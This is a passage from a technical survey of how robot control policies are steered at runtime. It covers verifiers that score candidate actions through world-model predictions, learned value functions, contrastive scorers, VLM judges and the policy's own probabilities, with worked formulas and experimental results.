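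The error fell steadily with all three methods. Repeated sampling gave the lowest error, and the Gaussian did almost as well. With 10,000 samples, OpenVLA's error was 59.3% lower. For the Gaussian method, the researchers fitted a power law to the results of four policies (OpenVLA, Octo, CogACT and SpatialVLA):

log e ≈ log a + b log k

Equivalently, e ≈ a·k^b, where e is the error of the oracle's choice among k candidates, and a and b are fitted constants, with b negative. If the line for OpenVLA starts at the error of a single action, a 59.3% fall in error over 10,000 samples gives b ≈ −0.10. Each tenfold increase in candidates then removes about 20% of the remaining error, and the 16 candidates that RoboMonkey used on the real robot would remove about 24% of the single-action error.

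Kwok, Zhang and colleagues repeated the design for CoVer, again with 1,000 states from Bridge V2, and fitted the same formula. Rephrasing the instruction gave a lower error than repeated sampling or the Gaussian for the same number of candidates. Taking several samples for each of several phrasings lowered the error further. They think this is because new wording leads to radically different actions, while repeated sampling under one instruction can get stuck near the same wrong action. This fits the evidence of contraction, since a policy whose noise has little effect may still respond to its instruction.

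In the first study, the oracle beat OpenVLA's greedy choice when selecting from more than 100 uniformly random actions. Random actions contain no information about the task, so all of it came from the oracle, which selected using the demonstrator's action. The power law doesn't depend on a good policy either. If points fill a space of d dimensions evenly, the distance from a given target to the nearest point shrinks roughly as k^(−1/d). With seven dimensions, b would be −0.14, and each tenfold increase in candidates would reduce the distance by 28%. The curves therefore partly measure how densely the candidates cover the space of actions. A trained verifier reduces the error less than the oracle does. RoboMonkey's reduced it by 21% with 64 candidates.

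The curves also measure distance to one recorded action, not task success. A centimetre of error is harmless while the arm crosses empty space but may ruin a grasp, and the average weights both equally. Equally good alternatives also count as errors. If the demonstrator took a cup by the handle, a successful rim grasp scores worse than a handle grasp that narrowly misses. The measure is therefore better suited to RoboMonkey's fine corrections than to FOREWARN's choice between grasps.

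## How do systems predict an outcome and then judge it?

A plan is a list of gripper positions, which is hard for a model trained on text and pictures to interpret. FOREWARN, the system that Wu and colleagues tested with the cup, therefore uses a world model to predict what would happen under each plan. A VLM then describes each prediction in a sentence, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle", so the system can choose among sentences instead of lists of numbers.

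### FOREWARN step by step

The world model is DreamerV3, a widely used design that predicts latent states, which are lists of numbers that summarise a scene far more compactly than an image. DreamerV3 has an encoder that turns camera images into latent states, a dynamics model that predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and a decoder that turns latent states back into images. Training favours latent states that the decoder can turn into the recorded images and that the dynamics model can predict.

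Once FOREWARN has its six candidates, it proceeds as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current camera images, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, into a latent state.
2. For each candidate, the dynamics model applies the plan's 64 actions one after another. Each prediction starts from the one before it, and no new camera image comes in along the way.
3. The system keeps 16 of the 64 predicted states, because neighbouring states are almost the same.
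4. A linear layer, which is a single matrix multiplication, converts each state into the format that Llama-3.2-11B uses for words. Llama-3.2-11B is an open VLM with 11 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues removed its own image encoder and put the world model there instead.
5. Llama writes an outcome narration for each candidate.
6. The same model receives the task and the six narrations as a multiple-choice question and picks the best one. The robot carries out that plan.

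The decoder plays no part in these steps. The researchers used its images to check what the world model was predicting.

Llama first had to learn to interpret latent states. Wu and colleagues wrote descriptions of recorded runs by hand, then trained the linear layer and a small add-on to Llama to reproduce them, changing only 0.27% of the model's parameters. The descriptions had to be specific, since "the robot grasps the cup" fits both the handle grasp and the rim grasp. In each training example, the input was the world model's prediction and the target was a description of what actually happened, so Llama could learn to allow for the world model's recurring errors.

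### Why the world model has to learn from failures

Wu and colleagues trained FOREWARN's world model on the 100 demonstrations and on the policy's own runs, including failures. They kept 50 of the 350 recordings for testing.

People giving demonstrations rarely knock a cup over. If a world model were trained only on their demonstrations, nearly every recording of a gripper closing near a cup would end with the cup in the gripper. The model would then probably predict a successful grasp even for a plan that misses the cup by two centimetres, which is the kind of plan the verifier needs to reject.

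Suppose 30% of the candidate plans would succeed. If the world model predicts success for all of them, the verifier can't tell them apart, and its choice succeeds 30% of the time. Now suppose the world model is right 80% of the time, for good and bad plans alike. It then correctly predicts success for 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of the candidates and wrongly predicts it for 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. If the verifier picks at random among these, its choice succeeds in 24 out of 38 cases, or 63% of the time.

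Runs of the policy also resemble the plans that the world model will later judge. Other groups have collected failures in different ways. The world model in *PiL-World* (2026), which is used to test policies, learned from successful demonstrations and from failed runs under human remote control. In *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch*, Wu, Si and colleagues (2026) ran versions of their policy saved at different stages of training, which should produce a wider range of mistakes than running only the finished policy.

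Cui, Arnaud and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMSTEER*, avoided collecting data for each task by training one world model on recordings of one-armed and two-armed robots, robot hands and people. They then used it in a laboratory that had supplied none of the data. They reason that the planned action already specifies most of the robot's motion and the current image already shows the parts of the scene that stay still, which leaves the model to learn how objects respond when something touches them. They consider this the most important and most difficult part of the prediction.

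Cui and colleagues checked their world model's predictions by having the verifier score short clips of real robot runs and then the predictions for the same actions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.79). The predictions therefore preserve much of the information the verifier uses, but their scores account for less than half of the variation in the real scores (0.66² ≈ 0.44). Steering may be harder than this test because it requires ranking several plans for the same moment, and their outcomes are usually more alike than the test clips, which each show a different moment.

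### What the component tests isolate

Wu and colleagues tested FOREWARN's narrations separately from the rest of the system, on 30 test runs for each of two tasks. They judged by hand whether each narration matched what had happened, because common text-similarity metrics could barely distinguish descriptions of a handle grasp from those of a rim grasp. The table gives the share of correct narrations.

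| Input to the model that wrote the narration | Model | Cup | Bag of chips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True future, as latent states | Fine-tuned Llama | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Predicted future, as latent states (FOREWARN) | Fine-tuned Llama | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Current images and the planned actions | Fine-tuned Llama | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| True future, as images | GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
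| Predicted future, as images | GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The first two rows differ only in whether the future is real or predicted, so comparing them shows that prediction errors reduced performance by three percentage points, or about two of the 60 runs. The bag was harder than the cup even when the model received the true future, which suggests that the difficulty was more in recognising what had happened to the bag than in predicting it.

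Comparing the second and third rows shows the value of a separate prediction step. Both versions of Llama learned from the same runs and handwritten descriptions, but 82% of narrations were correct with a world model and only 37% without one. This is probably because a world model can learn where a movement leads from every image in a recording, while the other version has only one sentence to learn from. The version without a world model also used compressed weights and a learning rate ten times lower, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a 45-point gap.

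GPT-4o, a general-purpose VLM from OpenAI, received no robot training. The fourth row uses true images instead of predicted ones, so its errors are errors of interpretation. Switching to predicted images lowered GPT-4o's score by 17 points, compared with three for Llama. Llama had been trained on the world model's predictions, but these low-resolution reconstructions were unfamiliar to GPT-4o.

The GPT-4o results are out of date, as much stronger VLMs have come out since that model's release in 2024. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy skipped the fine-tuning and used a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, to describe the predicted images. They also made the task easier. For the grasp, the prompt included an example image of a success, one of a failure, and a rule for telling them apart: the grasp has worked if the wrist camera shows only part of the cup's round edge. Their main results are for the whole system,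 so they give no narration accuracy to compare with GPT-4o's 52%.

Wu, Si and colleagues tested a newer visual verifier, ROBOMETER, more directly. It is a VLM with four billion parameters that scores how well a robot is progressing on a task described in words. On pairs of real runs, its scores matched people's judgment of which run was better 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right on every pair when the robot had to bring liquid to a cup of a particular colour, but on only 70% when the robot had to put a peg in the left or right hole. The researchers suspect the model is still poor at telling left from right.

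FOREWARN's appendix also reports accuracy at each stage, based on 20 runs each for the cup and the bag. In these runs, the system judged whether a single plan was acceptable instead of choosing among six. The world model's predictions were right 78% of the time, and the narrations were right 80% of the time. Llama's judgements based on the narrations were right 93% of the time, and the system's final verdicts were right 83% of the time.

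If a correct verdict required all three steps to be right, and their errors were independent, the system would have been right only 58% of the time (0.78 × 0.80 × 0.93). It did better because an error in one step often doesn't change the verdict. For example, the world model may predict that the gripper will miss the cup when it would actually knock the cup over, but the plan is unacceptable either way.

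Based on this breakdown, Wu and colleagues attribute the system's main failures to imprecise predictions, made worse by limited training data. In the narration test, however, using true futures corrected only about two narrations in 60. Llama may have learned to compensate for some of the world model's errors, which would explain the difference between the two results, but with so few runs the difference may also be due to chance.

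### Why FOREWARN puts outcomes into words

A system could instead use a classifier trained to label predicted latent states "success" or "failure" without narrating them first. Wu and colleagues built one on the same world model. With the original instructions, it was right 85% of the time, about as often as FOREWARN. When a new instruction, such as the warning about the oily handle, made a different grasp the right one, FOREWARN's accuracy fell to 75% and the classifier's to 23%.

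The classifier did much worse than guessing because it never received the instruction, so it kept approving the handle grasp, which was now wrong. In another version, Llama received both the predicted states and the instruction, and learned to answer "success" or "failure" without writing a narration first, but its accuracy still fell from 80% to 28%. During training, each task had always come with the same instruction, so the model could get the right answer without using it.

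With narrations, only the description of the movement needs robot data. Llama already has the general knowledge needed to decide whether an oily handle makes a grasp unsuitable.

A short narration leaves out details that the verifier may need. If it describes where the gripper holds a bag of chips but not how hard, the verifier can't judge whether the chips will break. The researchers therefore have to know in advance which details will matter.

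### Predicting several chunks ahead

FOREWARN's policy produces 64 steps at once, enough to show which part of the cup the gripper will grasp. Many policies plan much shorter chunks. Cui and colleagues found that predictions one step ahead were often too similar to rank reliably, so they predicted ten steps. Their verifier estimates the progress between each predicted image and the next, and adds up the estimates.

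Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy predict further ahead by alternating between the policy and the world model, as described earlier, for ten candidate plans in parallel. When an arm has to put a cup into one of two bins, the alternation continues until the predicted images show which bin the cup ends up in. A VLM then describes the outcomes in words, and the system merges descriptions that mean the same thing. The verifier might therefore choose between "left bin" and "right bin" instead of among ten separate plans.

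This method makes the policy depend on the world model as well. After the first chunk, the policy plans from predicted images, which may differ from any real image in its training data. For a simulated task of placing a nut on a peg, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy first trained the world model on 600 recordings. They then added 100 runs of plans produced by alternating between the policy and the world model, so that the world model could learn the actual results of such plans.

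The robot then executes the whole sequence before it uses the verifier again. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that the cup will be in the gripper after the first chunk. The policy will plan the next chunk for an arm holding a cup, and the robot will move its empty gripper to the bin. Executing only the first chunk and predicting again from a new camera image would limit the effect of such an error, but it would require more predictions.

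Researchers can also use the same alternation to test a policy without a robot. *PiL-World* feeds the last predicted image back to the policy and keeps a memory of what came before. *Physical Canvas* (2026) describes a world model that predicts images and touch, eight actions at a time. A policy in that work plans 32 actions at once, so the world model makes four predictions to cover the plan, each starting from the end of the previous one. The policy receives the predicted images and touch signals only after all four.

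### Running every candidate in a simulator

SEAL, which Wu, Li and colleagues built for a VLA that plans in words, uses copies of a simulator instead of a world model. The VLA writes down all the steps, which ones it has completed, and which one comes next. This written plan is often right even when the robot's movement is wrong. In one example, a robot that had to put a can of soup and some butter in a basket correctly wrote that it needed to pick up the soup, but then grasped the cream cheese.

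SEAL therefore checks each movement against the step the robot has just written. It simulates each of the ten candidates until the VLA is ready to write again. GPT-4o then receives an image from the start of the task and final images from the scene camera and the wrist camera. The prompt requires GPT-4o to first find the object in the starting image and then, for a picking step, check whether an object of the right shape is between the gripper's fingers. Wu, Li and colleagues found that guiding the model this way worked considerably better than asking it directly whether the step had succeeded.

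Checking one step at a time is simpler for the VLM than judging whether the movement will help with the whole task. But the check doesn't cover the written plan itself, so if the robot writes that it should pick up the wrong object, SEAL will favour movements that pick it up.

When GPT-4o accepts a candidate, SEAL copies the final state of that simulation into all the other copies, and the task continues from there. The predicted outcome becomes the actual outcome, so prediction is essentially perfect. The experiments are therefore a good test of the VLM's judgement, but they don't show how well the method would work when predictions are wrong. A physical robot can't try a movement ten times and keep the best result. Wu, Li and colleagues suggest that it could use a learned world model or a digital twin (a simulation built to match the real scene), but either would introduce prediction errors.

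Some errors remained even with perfect prediction. GPT-4o had trouble judging whether the gripper was holding an object, and it made more mistakes when one object hid another. Wu, Li and colleagues think the images from the robot's wrist camera were too unlike the images in GPT-4o's training data.

### Predicting touch as well as vision

Some outcomes hardly show up in camera images. Wu, Si and colleagues chose three such tasks for their system, ViTaL. In the first, a robot arm wipes either the orange or the black marks off a whiteboard, and an eraser pressed too lightly looks much like one pressed hard enough. In the second, the arm inserts a peg into one of two holes with a clearance of about one millimetre. In the third, it carries liquid in a dropper to a yellow or blue cup, and squeezing too hard on the way spills the liquid.

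They mounted a GelSight Mini, a sensor that photographs how its soft surface deforms on contact, on one of the gripper's fingertips. Their world model encodes the camera and touch images separately, but predicts both together from a planned movement. In the main experiments, the policy used only the cameras, so touch data affected the robot's actions only through steering.

Seeing the scene made the touch predictions more accurate. Wu, Si and colleagues measured the error in the model's predictions of how the sensor's surface would move. In the peg task, the error was 21% lower than for a model that had only touch, but in the wiping task it was only 2% lower. The position of a peg relative to a hole largely determines what the gripper will feel, whereas wiping feels much the same anywhere on the board.

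ViTaL uses the two kinds of prediction in turn. It first looks 16 steps ahead for ten candidates, alternating between the policy and the world model, and has ROBOMETER score the final predicted image of each. This settles which cup or hole the arm moves towards. The system then takes the first eight actions of the winning plan, ā, and adjusts them to improve the predicted contact. In simplified form, it looks for the actions a that maximise

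log p(a | ā, o) + β·R(z; ℓ)

The first term is high when a is a movement the policy might plausibly produce close to ā. In the second term, z is the predicted touch, ℓ is a description of the desired contact, such as "grasp lightly", and R measures how well they match. The number β sets how much weight touch receives. This second stage finds a by editing the plan instead of selecting one. ViTaL adds a little noise to ā and uses the diffusion policy to remove it in four steps, nudging the actions at each step in the direction that raises R.

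An existing model converts a touch image and a text description into vectors in the same space. The score R is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. ViTaL can therefore follow a new description of contact without a new scoring rule.

Picking the plan with the highest sum of visual and touch scores worked less well. The visual score often dominated, so the arm went to the right place but made poor contact. The two scores also suit different time spans, since it takes a while to see which cup the arm is heading for, but a slip or squeeze is over quickly.

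### How predictions go wrong

When a world model feeds its own predictions back in, errors carry over from each step to the next. As with the error margin described earlier, each step multiplies the existing error by a factor r and adds a new error ε, but here r can be greater than 1. If the initial error is zero, the error after N steps is ε(r^N − 1)/(r − 1), or Nε if r is 1. If ε is 0.1 millimetres, the error after eight steps is between 0.7 and 1.0 millimetres for any r between 0.95 and 1.05. After 64 steps, it is 1.9 millimetres if r is 0.95, 6.4 if r is 1, and 43 if r is 1.05. A long prediction may therefore be accurate or useless, depending on whether the movement tends to correct small errors or amplify them.

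Cui and colleagues measured a gradual rise in error over the ten steps they predicted. Wu, Si and colleagues limit this build-up in two ways. Their model predicts eight actions ahead at a time, so it feeds its output back only once to predict 16 steps ahead. They also train it to make three to five such predictions in a row and penalise the error after each one, which teaches it to work from its own imperfect predictions.

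Contact makes errors grow abruptly. A one-millimetre error stays about that size while the arm moves through empty space, but when the gripper closes, the same error can decide whether the gripper holds a cup or tips it over. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy partly attribute their system's weaker results on block insertion to this difficulty. Force is also a problem for a model with only cameras, because a firm grip and a weak one can look the same until the object slips.

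The details that decide success may also take up very little of the image. In ViTaL's whiteboard task, the marks cover only a few pixels of the front camera's view, so a decoder trained to match pixels is barely penalized for drawing them wrongly. Wu, Si and colleagues changed the training objective to also reward realistic detail, and the marks became clearer.

A realistic prediction can still be wrong. Adding touch to the world model made its predicted wrist-camera images of the whiteboard task more realistic as a group, but they matched the recorded images slightly less closely, pixel by pixel. If the model predicts a sharp image of a clean whiteboard when the marks would actually remain, the verifier can't detect the error from that image.

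Narration can hide the problem further, because "The robot grasps the cup by the handle" reads the same whether the world model's prediction was nearly certain or little better than a guess. When Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy ran FOREWARN for comparison, they prompted the verifier to "assume that each mode's outcome is exactly as described in the options". Their own method estimates the verifier's uncertainty but assumes the predictions and narrations are correct. They suggest including the world model's uncertainty in future work.

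A false prediction can affect more than the choice of plan. In the dropper task, ViTaL first aims for a light grasp, then switches to a heavy one to squeeze out the liquid as soon as any candidate's visual score passes 0.7. That score comes from a predicted image, so if the world model wrongly shows the dropper already at the cup, the robot could squeeze too early and spill the liquid on the table.

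ROBOMETER ranked runs slightly more accurately from predictions than from real images (85% against 83%), and so did the touch score (82% against 78%). These differences are within the margin of error. Wu, Si and colleagues suggest that predictions may be easier to rank because they smooth out sensor noise. However, the test averaged scores over whole runs, so a brief error had little influence. In steering, the choice depends on a single short prediction for each plan, and smoothing could remove the first sign of a slip.

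## How can a candidate be scored without predicting its outcome?

A direct scorer takes the current observation, the instruction and a candidate movement, and returns a number. It generates no images or descriptions of the future, so it avoids the errors that build up in a world model and usually needs much less computation. It learns about consequences only through training, so its score can reflect only what the training labels measured. Some scorers learn from demonstrations and others from the policy's own successes and failures. A few need no robot training because they use a general-purpose VLM or the policy itself.

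### Values learned from demonstrations

V-GPS (value-guided policy steering), by Nakamoto and colleagues, trains an action-value function on recorded demonstrations. The recordings contain no rewards, so the researchers add them. They treat the last three steps of each demonstration as success and give them a reward of 0, while every earlier step gets −1. They got better results with these values than with 1 for success and 0 for every other step.

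With these rewards, a value reflects how many steps remain. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before it, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.98, an action that leads to success after 20 more steps has a value of −16.6, and one that needs 22 steps has −17.9.

The function learns by comparing successive steps. An action's value should equal its reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, and training penalises the squared difference between the two. This rule alone can give much too high values to actions missing from the recordings, which is the extrapolation error described earlier. V-GPS therefore uses an algorithm called Cal-QL, which adds a second penalty:

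α · (E_policy[max(Q(o, a, ℓ), Q_ref(o, a, ℓ))] − E_data[Q(o, a, ℓ)])

The first average is over actions that a policy proposes, the second is over the recorded actions, and α sets the weight of the penalty. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the values of proposed actions relative to recorded ones. Because of the maximum, lowering a proposed action's value below Q_ref, the action's value under a reference policy, does not reduce the penalty further.

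Nakamoto and colleagues chose Cal-QL for two reasons. V-GPS ranks the candidates once without refining them, so the values should be close to those of the best behaviour the data supports, rather than the average demonstrator's. The same function also has to score actions from five different policies, and some of those actions will be unlike any in the recordings.

The robot can execute the candidate with the highest value, or it can choose at random with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/β). For the two actions above, the faster one is chosen 79% of the time if β is 1, 53% of the time if β is 10, and almost always if β is 0.1. With a very large β, all candidates are about equally likely to be chosen, and if they are independent samples, this is the same as running the policy without steering. β therefore sets how much the robot relies on the value function and how much on the policy. A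 small β works best when the value function is accurate, but it also makes the robot act on the function's errors.

The main weakness is that demonstrations contain few failures, and V-GPS labels the end of every demonstration a success. The value function therefore has few examples from which to learn what follows a missed grasp. It gives low values to slow or unfamiliar movements, so it can underrate an unfamiliar movement that would work well. It can also give a high value to a movement that looks familiar but would miss by a centimetre.

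V-GPS improved all five policies in its original tests, including OpenVLA. In later tests by Kwok and colleagues, however, OpenVLA did worse with V-GPS than alone. *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* reports the same for π0.5 on simulated tasks, and suggests that the value function was probably not trained on similar tasks. In *EVE*, Ali, Patlin and colleagues (2025) found that V-GPS greatly reduced the performance of π0, a VLA that plans in chunks of several actions. They suspect that scoring one action at a time leads to choices that don't fit together.

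### Preferences for the demonstrator's movement

RoboMonkey's verifier is trained on comparisons between actions. For each recorded moment, a policy generates a set of actions, and clustering reduces them to a smaller, more varied set. The system then compares every pair, so ten actions give 45 comparisons. In each pair, the preferred action is the one with the smaller root mean squared error relative to the demonstrator's action. Kwok and colleagues produced their 20 million comparisons this way and used them to train LLaVA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter VLM. They replaced its last layer, which normally produces words, with one that produces a single score, R.

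Training uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise comparisons into scores. The model gives the probability that action W beats action L as σ(R_W − R_L), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if W is two points ahead, it is 88%. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. It keeps falling as the gap widens, so training would push two almost equally good actions apart as strongly as a good one and a terrible one. Kwok and colleagues therefore changed the loss to

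−log σ(R_W − R_L − α(Δ* − Δ̂)²)

Δ* is the difference between the two actions' errors, Δ̂ is the gap between their scores, and α is again a weight. The extra term penalises score gaps that don't match the difference in error. It made the verifier more accurate, particularly on pairs of clearly different actions.

None of these labels depends on whether an action worked. The verifier learns what a demonstrator would probably have done, which is a good guide to success when there is only one sensible movement but can mislead when there are two. Suppose that, in otherwise similar scenes, 60% of demonstrators grasp an object 10 mm to the right of its centre, 40% grasp it 10 mm to the left, and a grasp in the middle fails. Whenever the demonstrator went right, the middle grasp is closer to the demonstration than the left grasp is, so it beats the left grasp in 60% of comparisons. The verifier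 therefore learns to score a grasp that fails above one that works. RoboMonkey can make this mistake because the Gaussian it fits to the policy's samples can produce such in-between actions.

The same labels suit small corrections much better. *RoVer* (2025) trains a scorer on variations of expert actions, and the scorer also predicts which direction of change would improve an action. At runtime, the system generates extra candidates along that direction instead of spreading them evenly around the policy's action. *VeriSpace* (2026) trains its verifier to judge progress towards the goal as well as fine spatial differences between actions.

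### Matching movements to instructions

A robot may also move precisely but reach for the wrong object. CoVer, the system by Kwok, Zhang and colleagues that rephrases instructions, has a verifier to catch this error. Training the verifier requires examples of movements that don't match their instructions, which demonstrations don't contain. Artificial mistakes tend to look unrealistic, and labelling real ones by hand is expensive.

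CoVer gets its wrong examples through contrastive learning. It takes a batch of recordings and treats the movements in all the other recordings as wrong for the scene and instruction at hand. One network turns the camera image and the instruction into a vector f. Another turns the robot's recent movements and the planned chunk into a vector a. Both vectors have length 1, and the score is their inner product, s = f · a. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The loss for recording i in a batch of B recordings is

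−log [exp(s_ii) / (exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_iB))]

where s_ij compares the scene and instruction of recording i with the movement of recording j. Training lowers this loss by making the true pair more similar than the other pairs. A mirrored loss does the same in the opposite direction, matching each movement to its scene and instruction. The training set of 20 million samples also pairs each movement with several phrasings of its instruction, so that the score depends less on wording.

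At runtime, CoVer chooses the phrasing whose candidate movements have the highest average score, then the highest-scoring movement from that phrasing. Suppose the candidates from one phrasing score 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and those from another all score 0.5. The averages are 0.34 and 0.5, so the robot executes a movement from the second phrasing, even though another candidate scored 0.9. Averaging protects against a single score that is too high by mistake.

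The wrong examples also limit what the verifier can learn. Most of them come from other scenes and tasks, so they are easy to tell from the right movement. Very few will show the right movement shifted by a centimetre, so a reach towards the correct cup may get a high score even if the gripper will miss it. Some of the movements treated as wrong would have worked, because two recordings in the same batch may need nearly the same motion.

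### Learning from the policy's own successes and failures

Researchers normally run a new policy many times to measure how often it succeeds. *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* uses those runs to train a verifier. Its system, UF-OPS, needed only 60 runs per task on a real two-armed robot, and a person recorded whether each run succeeded.

The paper illustrates the idea with a simulated point that has to pass through one of two gaps in a wall. Half the demonstrations go through a wide gap and half through a narrow one, and all of them succeed, so they give no sign that the narrow gap is riskier. The policy learned both routes, but small random disturbances often made it hit the wall at the narrow gap. After 1,000 runs, a classifier had learned to score movements towards the wide gap more highly, and choosing the highest-scoring of 30 candidates raised the success rate from 59%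 to 90%.

The label describes a whole run, but the verifier has to score single decisions. UF-OPS turns the run's label into targets for each step in two ways. Its success classifier uses the run's outcome as the target for every step. Its time-to-success estimator gives step t the target γ^(T−t) if the run succeeds at step T, and zero if the run fails. With γ at 0.99, the target is 0.90 ten steps before success and 0.37 a hundred steps before, so the estimator favours faster routes. It did much better than the classifier at putting a cap on a pen, the longest of the five real tasks, and about equally well on most of the others.

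Copying the outcome is crude. If the robot picks up a cup perfectly and drops it ten seconds later, the perfect grasp counts as a failure. These errors even out over many runs. If 70% of the runs with such a grasp succeed, the best prediction for it is 0.7, which is a meaningful number. Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as

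Q(x, a) = Pr(success | x, a, and the base policy from then on)

where x is the observation plus any history the verifier uses. With 60 runs, however, only a few will contain similar grasps, and one unlucky drop can distort the score. The definition also assumes that the base policy takes over after this decision, although the verifier will in fact steer the later decisions too. A grasp that the base policy usually fumbles may be a good choice for a steered robot.

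A more damaging problem is that a verifier can predict success without using the candidate at all. If the cup has already fallen over, the run will probably fail whatever the robot does next. A verifier that relies on such clues may classify recorded runs accurately, but it is useless for steering, because all the candidates start from the same scene and get the same score. UF-OPS reports this problem with a verifier trained on actions with added noise, which ignored the actions entirely. For its classifier, UF-OPS added a loss that pushes apart the internal representations of successful and failed steps. Without this loss, the classifier brought no improvement on a simulated two-armed task, though on a task with a peg the loss made almost no difference.

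Verifiers of this kind also depend heavily on the policy whose runs they were trained on. UF-OPS trained two policies for the same simulated tasks, one on demonstrations by people of varying skill and the other on demonstrations by proficient operators. A verifier trained on one policy's runs gave no clear benefit when it was used to steer the other policy.

Hsieh and colleagues also copied each run's outcome to every step in that run. They collected 100 runs per task and gave their verifier the observations and actions from up to three earlier decisions. This history can show, for example, whether the robot has just tried a grasp and failed. On four simulated tasks, the average success rate was 82.3% with history, 80.3% without it, and 77.5% with a random choice between two candidates.

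*DiVeR* changes how much each step counts. While the arm crosses empty space, successful and failed runs contain nearly the same movements, so a copied label carries little information about which movement is better. Such moments make up most of a run. DiVeR therefore concentrates training on moments where the policy's own samples disagree. At each recorded moment, it draws several candidates and computes

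u_t = (1/d) · (Var[z_1] + … + Var[z_d])

where z_1 to z_d are the numbers that represent a candidate inside the policy, and each variance is taken across the candidates. DiVeR then rescales u_t within each run to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. From the result, ũ_t, it calculates the weight of that moment in training:

w_t = exp(λũ_t)

If λ is 1, a moment one standard deviation above the run's average counts 2.7 times as much as an average moment, and a moment one standard deviation below counts 0.37 times as much. The high weights tend to fall just before the robot grasps or places something. In RoboCasa, a π0.5 policy succeeded in 54.7% of attempts with these weights and 50.6% with equal weights.

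The weights don't correct the labels. A good grasp in a run that fails later is still labeled a failure, and the weights give that label more influence because disagreement is high just before a grasp. Disagreement is also an imperfect guide to importance. DiVeR reports that u_t correlates with a measure of importance based on simulated outcomes, but Liu, Sun and colleagues found that candidates differed at least as much at moments when the choice didn't affect success.

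The DiVeR verifier is a tiny network that takes only the policy's internal representation of a candidate as input. This worked better than giving it the image and the raw actions, which brought the success rate to 50.2%. However, the system needs access to the policy's internals, which a policy behind an online interface would not provide.

The DiVeR paper compares DiVeR without any prediction to a baseline that runs each candidate in a copy of the simulator and has ROBOMETER, the VLM that scores progress, judge the resulting images. The baseline had essentially perfect predictions but succeeded 50.1% of the time, compared with 54.7% for DiVeR. However, DiVeR had learned from this policy's runs on the same set of tasks, while ROBOMETER is a general-purpose judge. The result suggests that training on relevant failures can matter more than predicting outcomes accurately, but a ROBOMETER trained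 on the same runs might have done better.

### Asking a VLM without robot training

Using an ordinary VLM to pick the best candidate would avoid the time spent collecting runs for every new policy and task. Hsieh and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 and GPT-6, giving them the instruction, camera images, the robot's state and the two candidates as lists of actions. Neither model achieved a higher average success rate than their small verifier, though they tested GPT-5 on only 60 attempts. A list of gripper movements is probably a poor way to present a candidate to a model trained mainly on text and pictures.

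VERITAS, the system in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, instead has the VLM draw a path for the gripper. At the start of a task, the VLM reads the instruction and the first camera image and names the relevant object, which a detection model locates in the image. The VLM then proposes a series of points on the image that trace the path the gripper should follow. After that, the system doesn't need the VLM. It projects each candidate chunk's gripper positions onto the image and scores the chunk by its negative distance from the nearest part of the trace, so closer chunks score higher.

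A person can easily inspect the reasoning by checking whether the trace leads to the right object. But the trace never changes, so if the cup rolls away, the highest score still goes to movements towards its old position. The researchers expect the method to struggle in scenes that change quickly. The trace is also drawn on a flat image and leaves out depth, so a gripper well in front of the cup may appear to be on target. The score ignores how far the gripper is open and which way it is turned. It also doesn't reward progress, because a chunk that stays still on the trace or moves backwards along it is as close to the trace as one that moves forwards. VERITAS relies on the policy to get these things right, which is reasonable as long as all the candidates are competent movements and differ mainly in where they go.

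In Ali and colleagues' system, EVE, the VLM chooses among the policy's own movements. EVE samples 40 movements from the policy and shows the VLM the five most distinct ones as lines on the camera image, because 40 overlapping lines would be unreadable. A second VLM-based verifier receives an image with the goal marked, but without the candidates, and picks a corrective move, such as a nudge to the left, from a fixed list. This gives EVE an alternative when all the policy's samples are bad.

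EVE converts both answers into trajectories and takes their weighted average, z. The policy then generates a new movement, and EVE pulls it slightly towards z at each denoising step, so the result usually matches none of the original candidates. Executing z directly worked much worse, perhaps because the moves on the list are too coarse. Because the VLM is slow, EVE queries it only when the policy's new plans differ sharply from its earlier plans for the same moments, which EVE treats as a sign of trouble.

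Combining verifiers can compensate for one verifier's mistake. In one simulated run, the robot had to pick up a drinks can. The VLM that compared trajectories chose a useless one, while the other verifier suggested a nudge to the left. Their average was a small shift to the left, which was enough for a stable grasp. Averaging can also weaken a correct answer. In tests with π0, the combination did better on average than either verifier alone, but the trajectory comparison alone worked best for stacking blocks.

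### Scores from the policy itself

Scoring a candidate by the policy's own probabilities takes the least compute. In *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) first tried executing the sample with the highest probability under the policy. This helped only in some cases, because the samples from a fine-tuned policy are often nearly identical.

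Their alternative, MG-Select, measures how strongly a prediction depends on the policy's inputs. It applies to policies that output actions as tokens. For every token, the policy makes one prediction with all its inputs, P, and another, M, with the instruction, the state of the arm or both hidden. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, added up over the tokens:

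KL(M‖P) = Σ_v M(v) · log(M(v)/P(v))

where v runs over the possible tokens. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 50% when it can't use the instruction. If the instruction changes this to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.51. If it changes it only to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.02. The first token always adds the same amount for every candidate, because nothing distinguishes the candidates before it. Differences arise only because the tokens already chosen affect the predictions for later ones.

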